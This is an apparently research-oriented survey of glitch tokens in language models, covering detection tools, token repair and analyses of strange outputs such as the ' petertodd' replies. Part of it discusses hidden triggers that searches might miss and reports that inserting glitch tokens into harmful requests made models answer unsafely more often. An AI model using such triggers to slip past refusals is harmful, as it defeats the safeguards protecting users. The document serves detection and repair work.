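because an average cannot exceed the largest of the numbers in it. The token can at best tie for first place, and only if every token with a positive weight has the same logit. For a token strictly inside the hull this happens only when h is zero.

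For example, suppose three tokens have the embeddings (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−2, −2), and a fourth token's embedding is their average with weights 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, which is (0.4, 0.4). If h = (3, 1), the first three logits are 6, 2 and −8, and the fourth is 1.6. A different h can change which token wins, but the fourth token never will. If the model adds biases to the logits, the proof still works if we append each token's bias to its embedding as an extra coordinate and append a 1 to h. The relevant hull is then the hull of these longer vectors.

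A LessWrong user proposed that glitch tokens lie inside the hull, and tried to test the idea on GPT-J. Standard software couldn't compute a hull in 4,096 dimensions, so the user drew 3 million random directions in place of h and recorded which token scored highest for each. A token inside the hull would never score highest. Across all 50,257 tokens, the average is about 60 times per token.

In GPT-J, 510 tokens never won, or 1% of the whole vocabulary. They included " SolidGoldMagikarp" and 85 of the 133 tokens (64%) that the discoverers had classed as truly weird. Chance cannot explain the 510, because when the user repeated the test with randomly generated embeddings as a control, every one of them won at least 16 times.

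The result is much weaker evidence that the tokens lie inside the hull. A token close to the centroid will almost never get the highest score in a random draw, even if it is outside the hull, because its score hardly varies. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is so close to GPT-J's centroid that its scores have only about 0.06 times the spread of an average token's. The highest of 50,257 independent scores with a standard deviation of 1 is typically a little above 4. To match that, a token whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.06 would have to score about 70 of its own standard deviations above its average. The control doesn't address this, since random vectors in 4,096 dimensions all have nearly the same length.

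Ordinary characters are further evidence of this. Of the first 93 tokens in the vocabulary, which are single letters, digits and punctuation marks, 72 never scored highest either. At least 41 of these must be letters or digits. GPT-J writes such characters without difficulty, as it did with the random strings in the discoverers' repetition test, where it also repeated a fifth of the glitch tokens. If it always took its top choice, the tokens it repeated cannot be inside the relevant hull.

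The test also may not have used the relevant vectors. The user's argument treats GPT-J as having one embedding matrix, but it has two, and only the output embeddings and biases determine which tokens the model can produce. If the vectors came from the input matrix, the test describes how tokens are represented as inputs to the network. A linear program could check whether each token's output embedding and bias lie in the hull of the others, without constructing the hull.

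The gradient pushes an unused token away from the final states that occur in practice. The token can move far outside the hull in that direction and still never be selected, because the model never produces a final state that points towards it. The user guessed that training moves unused tokens to the middle of the cloud because they are safe from selection there, but the gradient doesn't pull them towards the middle.

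### Undertraining or learned structure?

Critics of the hidden-conditional argument say that glitch behaviour comes from a lack of training, not from learned structure. They are right about how a model processes a token as input if that token never occurs in the training text. When the input embedding is separate from the output embedding, it stays close to its random initial value, and any consistent response to it is a by-product of what the network learned for other purposes.

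Training does affect whether the model writes an unused token. Every training step corrects the model for any probability it gives to that token, so it learns never to produce it. This is one of the most heavily trained behaviors in the network. It isn't a hidden conditional, because the probability is low in every context rather than only after a trigger, although users notice it only when they ask for the token. The commenter on GPT-2 added that the circuits that copy earlier text may not work for a token they never had to copy. On that view, the model fails to repeat the token both because it learned to suppress it and because it never learned to copy it.

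Lao Mein goes further and disputes that most glitch tokens were missing from training. *A New Class of Glitch Tokens* ends by promising a post on why they are unlikely to have been excluded from the data and how they improve a model's performance. LessWrong's *Glitch Tokens*, a list of posts on the subject up to January 2025, includes one later post by Lao Mein, a catalogue of glitch tokens published the next day. Judging by the titles, the promised post is not on the list, so the case has to rest on the counts and on the discussion in *Lao Mein's Shortform*.

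A token can occur in the data and still glitch. Lao Mein reports glitches in GPT-2 for " practition", with 13 cases, and "ortunately", with 14, but mostly not for " volunte", with 34, or " behavi", with 65. These results suggest a threshold of about 15 cases, but four tokens are too few to establish one. Also, " petertodd" and "ertodd" are well-known glitch tokens in GPT-3 despite having 29 and 125 cases, although the comparison isn't exact because GPT-3 trained on a different collection of text.

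But 13 cases in a collection of this size are very little training. In a model with separate input embeddings and the decay rate used above, half of what the model learned from one occurrence would be gone after about 69,000 steps. A token can therefore occur in training and still be under-trained. The counts refute only the stronger claim that someone removed the strings altogether. That claim isn't needed to explain " practition", because the merging procedure accounts for it without any filtering.

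The model may also have learned from the few cases. In all of them, " practition" is followed by the rest of a longer word, such as "practitioning" or a misspelled "practitioner", so a model that completes the word when asked to repeat the fragment is following its training data. A model can still output the fragment without completing it. When someone asked davinci-instruct-beta to repeat " TPPStreamerBot", it once answered "TPP practition", although we can't tell from the text alone whether it used the single token or spelled the word from smaller pieces.

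The encoding-error tokens are harder for the undertraining account to explain. Lao Mein counted 9,468 instances of a 64-character token of this type in OpenWebText, which is nearly as many as for " practitioner", and all of them came from archive.org. If this token glitches as shorter ones of the same type do, the cause can't be rarity alone. It appeared often in training, but only in long runs of the same garbled text, where the best prediction is usually more of that text, so the model couldn't learn how the token behaves in a sentence.

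In the shortform discussion, Lao Mein suggested, as a devil's advocate, that models learn to skip such tokens, which helps them learn from pages full of spam without damaging the embeddings of other tokens. The same discussion includes some short, relevant tests on GPT-2, each of which inserted a token into the phrase "Paris is the capital of" and let the model continue. With an encoding-error string, one continuation discussed France as if the string weren't there, and another described an Arab country. With a circled letter "i" that is common in geological archives, the continuation was about mines. With "ertodd", it was about cryptocurrency two times out of three.

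The last result is good evidence of learning, because the username " petertodd" belongs to a Bitcoin developer and random values would not produce that association. So at least one famous glitch token has an input embedding that carries information from the training data, and lack of training can't fully explain its behaviour.

The evidence for learned skipping is much weaker. There were only a few continuations per token, and GPT-2's answers were poor even without an inserted token, with one version naming Paris as the capital of the European Union. More importantly, an input that carries no information may have little effect on a continuation whether or not the model learned to skip it. Testing for learned skipping would require inserting a random vector that was never part of training and checking whether the model ignores the glitch token more completely than that vector. One reply to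 the suggestion that skipping was intended offered a simpler explanation, that OpenAI built the vocabulary before cleaning the data and nobody checked the result.

Researchers could separate these causes by training copies of one small model that differ only in how often a chosen token occurs, in what contexts it occurs, and whether weight decay applies to it. Land and Bartolo knew of no systematic comparison of weight-decay settings for rare tokens in recent language models. Most of the evidence comes from finished models that differ in many ways at once.

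## How well searches of the weights and vocabulary find them

If training leaves unused tokens in predictable places, a researcher can look for glitch tokens there before seeing any strange behaviour. The first rule of thumb, from Rumbelow and Watkins, was to look near the centre of the embeddings. This works for GPT-J, but in GPT2-xl glitch tokens tend to be far from the centre. In 2024 Land and Bartolo replaced the rule with two measures derived from how training changes each embedding matrix.

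### Ranking tokens by their embeddings

The measure for models with tied embeddings relies on the shared direction in which training pushes unused tokens. It needs some tokens that are certainly unused, such as placeholder entries that developers reserve for later, or tokens for byte values that never occur in valid text. If there are n of these reference tokens, their average output embedding is

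r = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n

and the cosine distance of any token i from this average is

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the length of a vector. The distance is 0 for a token that points the same way as the reference tokens and 2 for one that points the opposite way. Suppose the reference tokens are at (−3.7, −2.1) and (−4.2, −1.8), so that r is (−3.95, −1.95). A token at (−2, −0.5) has a distance of 0.02 and is suspicious, although it is only about half as long as r. A token at (1, 2) has a distance of 1.80.

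When a model's input and output embedding matrices are separate, Land and Bartolo use the length of the input embedding, ‖eᵢ‖, which tends to be small for unused tokens. This measure needs no reference tokens.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo run their three prompts on a fixed 2% of the vocabulary. Besides the prompt with 19 worked copies, one prompt imitates an assistant that quotes a phrase back before explaining it, and another repeats the token many times. A normal token should become very probable in such a context.

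They checked this shortcut on OLMo v1.7 by running the prompts on all 49,575 eligible tokens, which confirmed 191. The top 2% when ranked by input length, 993 tokens, included 175 of these, or about 92%. A random sample of the same size would have contained about four. Four variants of the output measure did about as well, with 177 to 179 confirmed. All the measures also tracked how often a token occurred in OLMo's training data, from tokens that never occurred to the most common ones.

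This is the best support for the critics' claim that researchers can find glitch tokens by inspecting the weights. But the 92% was measured against a strict test that misses some troublesome tokens, and it comes from one model. In OLMo, 18% of the tested candidates were under-trained, so such tokens were clearly becoming rare before the cut-off. In Alibaba's Qwen1.5 32B the figure was 83%, or 2,450 of 2,966, and the 2% limit probably left many more under-trained tokens untested.

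### What the ranking leaves out

Land and Bartolo exclude two kinds of token for which they cannot automatically build suitable prompts. One kind contains only part of a character. UTF-8, the standard way to store text, uses one to four bytes per character, and a tokenizer that merges bytes can create a token that ends in the middle of a character. The other kind is unreachable, meaning that converting the token to text and tokenizing that text produces different tokens. Cohere's Command R models have over 1,400 unreachable emoji tokens, whose embeddings indicate that they are untrained.

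A token that no text can produce with one version of the software may be reachable with another, so it may not be safe to ignore. OLMo has over 200 unreachable tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks, and many of them seem to have occurred in its training data. Land and Bartolo traced this partly to a change in a tokenizer library.

The rankings also require the weights, which most commercial developers don't release. For closed models, Land and Bartolo had to guess candidates. OpenAI publishes its tokenizers, and several open models have vocabularies based on GPT-4's, so they tried tokens that were under-trained in those open models. They asked each chatbot to put a Python list of "passwords" on separate lines without changing them. All the OpenAI models older than GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong.

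For Anthropic's Claude 2, they had a tokenizer but no related open model, so they looked for long tokens contained in even longer ones, which are likely to be left over from merging. Some of these tokens caused problems in Claude 2.1, but none did in the Claude 3 models, which seem to use a different tokenizer. An outsider without the weights or the vocabulary can still type strange strings, but doesn't know which of them are single tokens.

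### Other ways to search

Later tools use other signs that a token is abnormal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) observed in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models* that glitch tokens cluster in the embedding space. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links each token to its nearest neighbours, divides the graph into clusters and tests a 5% sample of each. It keeps the clusters whose samples contain glitch tokens, then repeats the process on the tokens in those clusters. GlitchHunter took about a fifth of the time of a complete search, but found only 63% of the glitch tokens on average.

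In *GlitchProber*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) instead examined activations, the numbers a network computes while processing an input. In Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-chat, they found that activations for glitch tokens differed from those for normal tokens, and that the differences were larger in later layers. They trained a simple classifier on a labelled sample to recognise these differences. This approach requires running the model on each token, so it is not strictly weight inspection.

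Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, search for tokens that make the model uncertain. They ask it to repeat a token t and measure the entropy of its prediction,

H(t) = −Σᵥ p(v | t) log p(v | t)

where the sum runs over every possible next token v. Entropy is zero if the model puts all its probability on one token, and about 2.08 if it divides the probability evenly among eight. The search starts at some token, c, and considers the 32 tokens with the closest embeddings. It estimates their entropies from the gradient at c,

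H(t) ≈ H(c) + ∇H(c) · (eₜ − e꜀)

and runs full tests on the eight with the highest estimates. The one with the highest actual entropy becomes the next starting point. A token counts as a glitch only if the model fails to repeat it with three differently worded prompts.

Wu and colleagues had each method test 2,000 tokens in each of ten models. GlitchMiner found 980 glitch tokens per model on average, compared with 886 for Land and Bartolo's ranking by embedding length and 83 for GlitchHunter. The ranking did slightly better than GlitchMiner on Qwen2.5, but on Llama-2-7B-chat it found only 186 glitch tokens to GlitchMiner's 532. The ranking tests the tokens with the shortest embeddings first, so at least 346 of the glitch tokens GlitchMiner found in Llama-2-7B-chat were not among the 2,000 shortest. Many tokens that consistently fail in that model therefore do not stand out by embedding length.

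GlitchMiner searches for tokens that give the model's predictions high entropy, so it isn't guided towards a token for which the model always gives the same wrong word with high confidence. For the same reason, it could miss a hidden conditional that reliably produced one fixed answer, which is the sort of behaviour that people worried about hidden triggers most want to find.

*One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents GlitchQuiz, a set of tests inspired by the way people learn language. Its developers report that it detects glitch tokens better than earlier methods. They disclosed their findings to nine providers, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

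### How many there are depends on the test

Published counts of glitch tokens differ greatly, even for nearly the same model. In *GlitchCleaner*, a paper on repairing glitch tokens, Fan, Li and Li (2026) tested nearly the whole vocabulary of Llama-2-7B-chat with a single repetition prompt, as Zhang and colleagues had done. The table compares their counts with those of two stricter searches. Land and Bartolo list their model only as Llama2 7B, while the others used the chat version.

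| Search | Tokens tested | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | 639 | Probability below 1% on all three prompts | 20 |
| Wu and colleagues | 2,000 | Wrong on all three repetition prompts | 532 |
| Fan and colleagues | 31,771 | Wrong on one repetition prompt | 4,743 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 32,000 | Wrong on one repetition prompt | 6,425 |

The highest count is over 300 times the lowest. Even the counts from the two single-prompt searches differ by 1,682, although both searches used almost the same question. Fan and colleagues left out 229 tokens, which can explain only a small part of the gap. They also started the model's answer with a phrase introducing the repeated string, which may explain much of the rest.

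Broader tests include failures that are not very mysterious. Li and colleagues counted a token as a glitch token if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or give its length. Their glitch tokens include the German word "wurden", which a Llama 2 model repeated as "werden", and a slur that GPT-4 refused to repeat. By this standard, glitch tokens made up more than 2% of the tokens in three public datasets of instructions and chatbot conversations, a rate too high for the trigger of a hidden conditional.

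In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) applied the same three tasks to every vocabulary entry in ten open models. The share of entries that failed at least one task ranged from 11.86% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% in Mistral-7B. Across all ten models, 265,098 entries failed at least one task, but only 146,079, or about 8% of the combined vocabularies, failed the repetition task. In about a fifth of the failures, the model could repeat and spell the token but couldn't count its characters.

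The number of failures also depends on the size of the model. Llama 3.1 has the same vocabulary at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, yet the smaller model failed on 22,026 entries and the larger on 15,878. If the test measured only how often a token occurred in training, two models trained on similar text should give similar counts, so some of the smaller model's failures must reflect its limited ability to spell and count. The figure of 12 to 20% is therefore useful to someone who needs a model to handle strings exactly, but it greatly overstates the number of tokens like " SolidGoldMagikarp".

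### Repairing a token by splitting it

*GlitchPatch* is mainly a method for fixing these failures without changing the model. In one of the models, "fortawesome", part of the name of an icon library, is a single glitch token. When a user asked about it, the model described a game about building forts. When the user put a space in the middle, the model received normal tokens and described the icon library. A vocabulary usually has several ways to write the same text, so Tang and colleagues get the same benefit without the space by replacing the glitch token with smaller tokens that spell the same string.

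A simpler approach is to delete the tokenizer's rule for making the glitch token. They tried this first on two models, and it repaired 37% and 41% of the glitch tokens. But it also broke 6 to 10% of the normal ones, which raised the overall failure rate in both models. Tokenizers build long tokens from shorter ones, so deleting the rule for "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B left the tokenizer unable to build "Infrastructure", and the model then failed on that word too.

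*GlitchPatch* leaves the tokenizer alone and makes the replacement afterwards. For each glitch token it lists sequences of normal tokens that spell the same string, and uses a quick estimate to choose up to eight. It scores each of these on m = 12 test questions with the formula

U = F/m − 2R/m₊ − 0.02 × A/8

where m₊ is the number of questions the model answered correctly with the original token. F is the number of wrong answers that the replacement corrects, R is the number of right answers that it spoils, and A is the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the model originally got 6 questions right, and a replacement corrects 5 answers, spoils 1 and adds 2 tokens. The score is 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.005, or about 0.08. This is above the minimum of 0.05, so the replacement can go forward if it also passes a few separate checks. If it spoiled 2 answers, the score would be negative.

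The replacements repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average and reduced the failure rate from 14.88% of the vocabulary to 2.27%. No normal token got worse, because the design never replaces normal tokens. The repair also helped outside the original tests, in natural passages that contained a glitch token, where it reduced the loss on the next 32 tokens by 3.8%. Those 32 tokens were the same before and after the repair, so the pieces must have given the network more useful information than the single token did.

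The fault must depend on which vocabulary entries represent the text, since the weights and the text stay the same. The discoverers' test with nonsense strings had already suggested this. A conditional that responded to the text's meaning would probably still work after the change.

The repair is weaker evidence of why those entries are faulty. Replacing a token with smaller ones would also disable a backdoor planted to respond only to that token, because the network would never receive the trigger. The repair also doesn't distinguish a poor input embedding from a learned tendency not to output the token, because the model can read the smaller tokens and copy them one by one, which avoids both problems.

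Splitting every glitch token into single characters or bytes repaired only 48 to 54% of them in three models, even with no limit on length, while replacements chosen token by token repaired 85 to 89%. If the only problem were an untrained token, we would expect the choice of pieces to matter less, since single characters are among the most familiar entries in any vocabulary. But models rarely see a word as a long run of single characters, so the split may have introduced some of the remaining failures.

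Glitch tokens are undetectable in the sense that tests on ordinary inputs rarely reveal them, although a test of the vocabulary finds them easily. Tang and colleagues ran the ten models on four standard benchmarks, for a total of 31,640 answers. Only 1.9% of the questions contained a glitch token, and the repair changed whether the answer was correct in 7 cases. They also designed three tasks that depended on the tokens' strings, and the five models they tested failed at least one task for 70.7% of a random sample of glitch tokens.

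They also put glitch tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model. The original models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of these, and the repaired ones to 6.1%. Glitch tokens are therefore also a security issue, because the way a tokenizer divides a request can affect whether the model refuses it.

### Beyond single tokens

A vocabulary is a finite list, so a researcher who can query a model freely doesn't need a clever search for single tokens. Li and colleagues tested all 50,257 entries on GPT2-small in about six hours. Combinations are another matter:

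| Length of trigger | Number of possible triggers | Time at the same speed |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 50,257 | 6 hours |
| Two tokens | 2.5 billion | 35 years |
| Three tokens | 127 trillion | 1.7 million years |

These numbers are slightly too high because a tokenizer would merge some combinations into other tokens. A thousand machines could test the pairs in about two weeks, but the triples would take them 1,700 years. Newer, larger vocabularies would take even longer to search. Gemma 4's has 262,144 entries, which allow almost 69 billion pairs.

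Land and Bartolo's measures don't help find problematic pairs of tokens, because they rank tokens by vectors the model stores, and it stores no vector for a pair. Anything unusual about a pair arises only when later layers combine the two tokens. Two well-trained tokens can therefore look normal in both embedding matrices and still cause abnormal behavior together.

*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) concerns pairs of this kind. An incomplete token contains only part of a character and needs a neighbouring token to complete it. For example, one token may end with the first byte of a character and another may begin with the last byte. Together they can form valid text even if they almost never appear next to each other. Land and Bartolo leave incomplete tokens out of their search. Tang and colleagues cite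 this work among the evidence that some models still work, or even work better, when the same text is split into different tokens.

The improbable pairs show that researchers can search beyond single tokens if they have a theory of what goes wrong, though without one they have no obvious place to start. A researcher who suspects incomplete tokens, for example, can list them and combine only those that fit together, which leaves far fewer than 2.5 billion pairs.

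Some triggers don't correspond to any vocabulary entry. StarCoder2's tokenizer has no token for one byte value, so it replaces that byte with the token that marks the end of a document. Testing every vocabulary entry would miss this, because the byte has no entry to test. It would also miss the phrase that made Claude Opus 5 write messages like a user's, because the phrase consists of very common words. A study from May 2026 reports that some meaningless strings that nobody planted can make language models give harmful answers.

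### Anomalies that nobody has found

People who worry about hidden conditionals can argue that the success of these searches is misleading, because the only known glitch tokens are the ones somebody was able to find. If some anomalies are easy to find and others are impossible to find, researchers will report only the easy ones, and all anomalies will look easy to find. Wu and colleagues make a limited version of this point when they warn that older tools may miss tokens that don't fit the patterns those tools rely on.

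The obvious reply is that an argument from what nobody has found can support any conclusion. One could argue in the same way that models contain undetectable plans to help people, or undetectable poetry. Let H be the hypothesis that a model contains anomalies which no current method can find, and let F be the published findings. By Bayes' rule,

P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

If the findings would be the same whether or not hidden anomalies exist, then the findings don't change the probability that they exist. The selection argument therefore undermines the inference that all anomalies are findable because all the known ones are, but it gives no reason to think that hidden ones exist.

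For single tokens, a complete search gives an independent count for measuring how many glitch tokens more convenient searches miss. Ranking by input length missed 16 of OLMo's 191 confirmed tokens, and GlitchHunter missed 37% on average. These error rates cover only failures that the complete search was designed to recognise. A token that the model repeats correctly but that makes it give bad medical advice would pass every repetition test.

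For longer inputs, researchers could borrow a method that biologists use to count animals. If one search finds n₁ anomalies, a second and independent search finds n₂, and m of them appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

If one search found 100 anomalies and the other found 80, with 40 in common, the estimated total would be 200, with 60 still unknown. The estimate is too low if both searches tend to find the same easy cases, and it doesn't cover anomalies that neither search could ever find. A more direct check is to plant triggers and see whether a search finds them.

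### Finding them in advance

Calling glitch tokens findable can mean that a researcher who knows about the problem can list the affected tokens, or that someone would have found them without already knowing about it. The evidence for the first claim is very good. *GlitchPatch* took between 22 minutes and about two hours per model to build its replacements on eight GPUs, and Land and Bartolo's ranking can produce a list of suspicious tokens from little more than the embedding matrix.

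GPT-2's glitch tokens went undiscovered for roughly four years after its release because people had no reason to look for them. The evidence was in the weights the whole time, and measuring the length of an embedding was no harder in 2019 than in 2024. Land and Bartolo's search also indicated that GPT-2 had never been trained on two characters much more common than obscure usernames: the tab and the carriage return, which many text files contain at the end of each line.

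Once researchers have a reason to search, they can find other faults too. While looking for under-trained tokens, Land and Bartolo noticed that Google's Gemma models were splitting up special tokens for HTML tags, and the Gemma team released a fix. Land and Bartolo's tests also exposed a configuration error in a model from Stability AI. Both mistakes were in the software around the network and were close enough to the original problem for the same checks to reveal them.

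Land and Bartolo recommend that developers check for under-trained tokens after small test runs, before they train the full model. This can catch the known kind of fault before release, but only if developers run the check and act on the result. Meta released Llama 3 more than a year after the discovery of glitch tokens, and Land and Bartolo still confirmed 556 under-trained tokens in its 8-billion-parameter version.

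## Whether glitch outputs are incoherent

Most searches for glitch tokens record whether a model repeats a token correctly, but not what it writes when it fails. The critics' first objection is that these incorrect replies serve no purpose. Output can lack a purpose without being random, so showing that the replies are purposeless requires different evidence from showing that they are random.

### Random, consistent and goal-directed output

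Output is random if the replies change whenever someone repeats or rewords the prompt, and earlier replies don't help to predict the next one. It is consistent if the same reply or theme keeps coming back. A simple measure of consistency is the probability that two independent replies match,

M = q₁² + q₂² + … + qₙ²

where qᵢ is the share of replies of type i. With ten equally common replies M is 0.1, and if one reply appears 90% of the time M is at least 0.81.

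Goal-directed output can score low on this measure, because the words can vary while the outcome stays the same. Suppose a rare phrase makes a shopping assistant recommend a certain brand. If the assistant names the brand every time, it is consistent. If the shop stops selling the brand and the assistant starts sending customers to a competitor that stocks it, the assistant has adapted to an obstacle, which is evidence of a goal. Taking a series of different steps towards one result would also be evidence. A speech about ruling the world would not be evidence of a goal, because a model can write a villain's lines without sharing the villain's aims.

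### What the models wrote

Rumbelow and Watkins used twelve slightly different prompts to ask davinci-instruct-beta to repeat each token. The replies fell into several kinds:

| Kind of reply | Token in the prompt | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Various | "I can't hear you." |
| Refusal | Various | "You are not authorized to access this information." |
| Unrelated word | " DevOnline" | "dog" |
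| Another glitch token | "EStreamFrame" | "SpaceEngineers" |
| Insult | "StreamerBot" | "You're a jerk." |
| Invented spelling | "oreAndOnline" | "N-E-S-T-A-R-D" |
| Invented pronunciation | "oreAndOnline" | "It's pronounced 'noun'" |
| Religion | " Dragonbound" | "Deity" |

Most of these are good English, so the token does not disrupt the model's grammar. Some of the evasions would make sense if there were nothing between the quotation marks in the prompt.

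Many replies depended on the prompt's wording. " strutConnector" came back as "Comet", "Canyon" or "Cease", which share only a first letter. All twelve prompts produced "Deity" for " Dragonbound", but only one other token was as stable. Newer models also give unstable replies. Willison (2025), in *26th January 2025*, highlights " Nameeee" from a catalogue of DeepSeek's glitch tokens because the model sometimes interpreted it as an emoji and sometimes as a mathematical expression.

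Some replies changed between runs even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always produce the same text. "StreamerBot" led to an insult on one run and often to an evasion on the next. Rumbelow and Watkins guessed that the cause was floating-point error, which arises because computers round numbers to a limited precision. With rounding, the order of a calculation can change its result. In the common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 comes to 0 from left to right, because the format can't store 100,000,001. If the subtraction comes first, the answer is 1. Hardware that adds many numbers in parallel may not always add them in the same order, so a logit can differ slightly between runs. This changes the output only if the two highest logits are almost equal.

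The two replies to " guiActiveUn", "You are not a robot" and "You are a banana", both begin with "You are" and then diverge. This shows that two continuations were almost equally probable at that point, and a single near-tie like this can change the rest of a reply. It doesn't show that the model was picking words at random throughout.

### Substitutions that stay the same

The replies to " SolidGoldMagikarp" were far more stable. A reader of Rumbelow and Watkins's second post asked text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model, for words associated with the token, and the list began "Disperse, Allocate, Circulate, Divide, Spread". ChatGPT had already repeated the token as "distribute". These related models treated the token as meaning "distribute" in two different tasks, so the substitution was more than a copying error. An untrained input embedding that happened to point towards that meaning could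 cause this.

A prompt containing one glitch token also sometimes produced a different one. When asked to repeat a Japanese token that roughly means "dragon caller", davinci-instruct-beta sometimes wrote " Dragonbound", a token it never repeated on request. The model could therefore produce at least some of the tokens it seemed unable to repeat.

Another string, " newcom", appeared in an estimated 15% of many thousands of replies. It is a piece of "newcomer", and it isn't a glitch token because the models repeat it without trouble. The fragments "slaught", "senal" and " volunte" also recurred, but much less often. GPT-2 and GPT-J showed no sign of the " newcom" pattern. If GPT-3's embeddings for many glitch tokens were nearly alike, we would expect the same default reply to many of them, but OpenAI never released those embeddings.

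LessWrong users janus and jdp (2023) showed in *Anomalous tokens reveal the original identities of Instruct models* that such substitutions can survive further training. They asked instruct models (base models trained further to follow instructions) to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", noted a token that each one strongly favoured in its reply, and checked how probable that token was in five base models. For the last three models in the table, they also supplied the opening words of the reply.

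| Instruct model | Favoured token | Its probability | In the matching base model | Highest in the other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | "Re" | 24.43% | 0.30% | 0.20% |
| text-babbage-001 | "An" | 65.17% | 0.46% | 0.19% |
| text-curie-001 | "Go" | 11.91% | 2.79% | 0.007% |
| text-davinci-002 | "dis" | 99.99% | 32.04% | 0.04% |
| text-davinci-003 | "dist" | 99.84% | 32.74% | 0.06% |

The last three matches are very convincing, because the favoured token is hundreds of times more probable in the matching base model than in any other. The first two are weak, and the method found no match for text-davinci-001 or davinci-instruct-beta. The instruct models in the last two matches share a base, code-davinci-002, which gave about a third of its probability each to the start of "disperse" and the start of "distribute". Each instruct model came to favour one of the two.

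These results rule out the idea that glitch output is only noise. The post argues that a network processes a strange input with the same machinery as a normal one, so its errors reveal something about that machinery. jdp hoped to use such errors to recognise mesa-optimizers early enough to stop the training run. But janus had expected the matches because related models start from the same random values, which have no purpose. One commenter objected that a useful test for hidden goals would have to ignore such meaningless differences. These differences can arise easily. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) later found, in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, that models trained on exactly the same data still produce distinguishable text.

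### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

*The ‘ petertodd’ phenomenon* (Watkins, 2023) provides the best evidence of richer structure. The token " petertodd" is a Bitcoin developer's username. Watkins typically collected 250 replies to a prompt at temperature 0.7, and most of the replies have nothing to do with the developer. At a temperature T above zero, the model divides every logit by T, converts the results into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random. A theme that recurs in hundreds of replies sampled this way can't result from a single near-tie.

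Davinci-instruct-beta's answers about " petertodd" often named villains. When Watkins asked which Bible character was most closely related to the token, 101 of 250 replies named Satan, the Devil or Lucifer. The most common answers for other works included Sauron (78), Voldemort (89) and the Master from *Doctor Who* (151). There were exceptions: Gollum, with 71, came close to Sauron, and the replies about Hindu deities mostly named the three best-known gods. But the questions did not ask for villains, and chance is unlikely to explain why so many replies named them.

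In text-davinci-003, the token had a milder character and a link with artificial intelligence. Here Watkins used two controls. "petertogg" is a made-up name, and " gmaxwell" is another glitch token that is also a Bitcoin developer's username. The table shows how many replies mentioned AI:

| Prompt | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | About 15% | None | None |
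| Cross it with language | About 35% | About 4% | 6% |
| Let it steer human civilisation | Almost 60% | About 4% | About 4% |

These comparisons are the strongest part of the case. The controls had much the same prompt, look of the name and connection with Bitcoin, so these can't explain most of the difference. Something about the vocabulary entry itself must have affected the replies.

The same model often replaced " petertodd" with other glitch tokens. Of 2,000 attempts at a poem about " petertodd", 1,042 mentioned " Leilan" and 12 mentioned " petertodd". Leilan is a dragon goddess in the mobile game *Puzzle & Dragons*. When Watkins had text-davinci-003 complete "Leilan is the archetype of" 500 times, 93% of the replies included the word "goddess" and 87% referred to Mesopotamia. The figures for davinci-instruct-beta were 67% and 1%.

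Mesopotamian mythology has no goddess called Leilan, but Tell Leilan is an ancient site in Syria, in a region where people worshipped the goddess Ishtar. Watkins suggests that the model combined the few contexts in which it had seen the name. If so, the replies reflect learning from sparse data, which contradicts the claim in *For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (2025) that the tokens remained "semantically inert".

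In 2024, a LessWrong user reported that the token " Leilan" on its own makes GPT2-small produce long lists of creatures and gods, such as "Blazing Goddess of Power, Kali". The tokens " Dragonbound", "aterasu" and " TAMADRA" had the same effect. The user also ran each of two prompts 200 times on a modified GPT2-xl and got this behaviour every time. This consistency needs no deep explanation. Text dumps from the game Puzzle & Dragons were in the data used to build the vocabulary, and if GPT-2 also trained on some of them, a list of creatures is a good prediction of what comes next.

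### How much the prompts explain

Watkins got the first striking " petertodd" reply by adding "immediately!" to a request to repeat the token. The model spelled out, in hyphenated capitals, that nothing is fair in this world of madness. The same change produced nothing notable for any other glitch token. Watkins later took two odd lines from one reply, one of them describing the token as a "self-modifying loop", and put them in a new prompt. The replies were extremely malevolent, but they are weak evidence about the token because the model was partly continuing material that Watkins had selected for its strangeness.

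Readers can make a similar mistake with a neutral-looking prompt. The reader who had asked for word associations also gave text-davinci-003 a list of glitch tokens, described them as a coded language, and asked for a sentence in which the language's inventor described itself. The reply described a powerful being that could spread its code across the universe. When the reader removed the tokens and kept the rest of the prompt, the reply still contained the phrase "a sentient being, striving to reach my highest potential", so the grand tone came largely from the question.

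Glitch tokens other than " petertodd" have also elicited talk of domination. When Rumbelow and Watkins used ordinary prompts asking GPT2-xl to repeat glitch tokens, it occasionally output claims to be the most powerful entity in the universe.

The controls in the AI comparisons address only some of this criticism. Watkins noticed the AI theme before testing for it, and someone who looks through thousands of replies for a theme will usually find one. A more reliable test would choose the themes and prompts in advance, include many glitch tokens as controls, and have people classify the replies without knowing which token produced them.

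In a later experiment, *Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J*, Watkins collected 250 replies per prompt from each model and asked three chatbots to find the themes. One prompt called both tokens "archetypes" and asked what they represented "respectively", a wording that would encourage a contrast between any two names. The chatbots found contrasts but didn't always agree on them. For GPT2-small, one chatbot described " petertodd" as an authority figure and " Leilan" as a supportive woman, while another linked " Leilan" with rulers and " petertodd" with disruption of the established order. The experiment had no control pair of made-up names, so we can't tell how much of the contrast came from the tokens.

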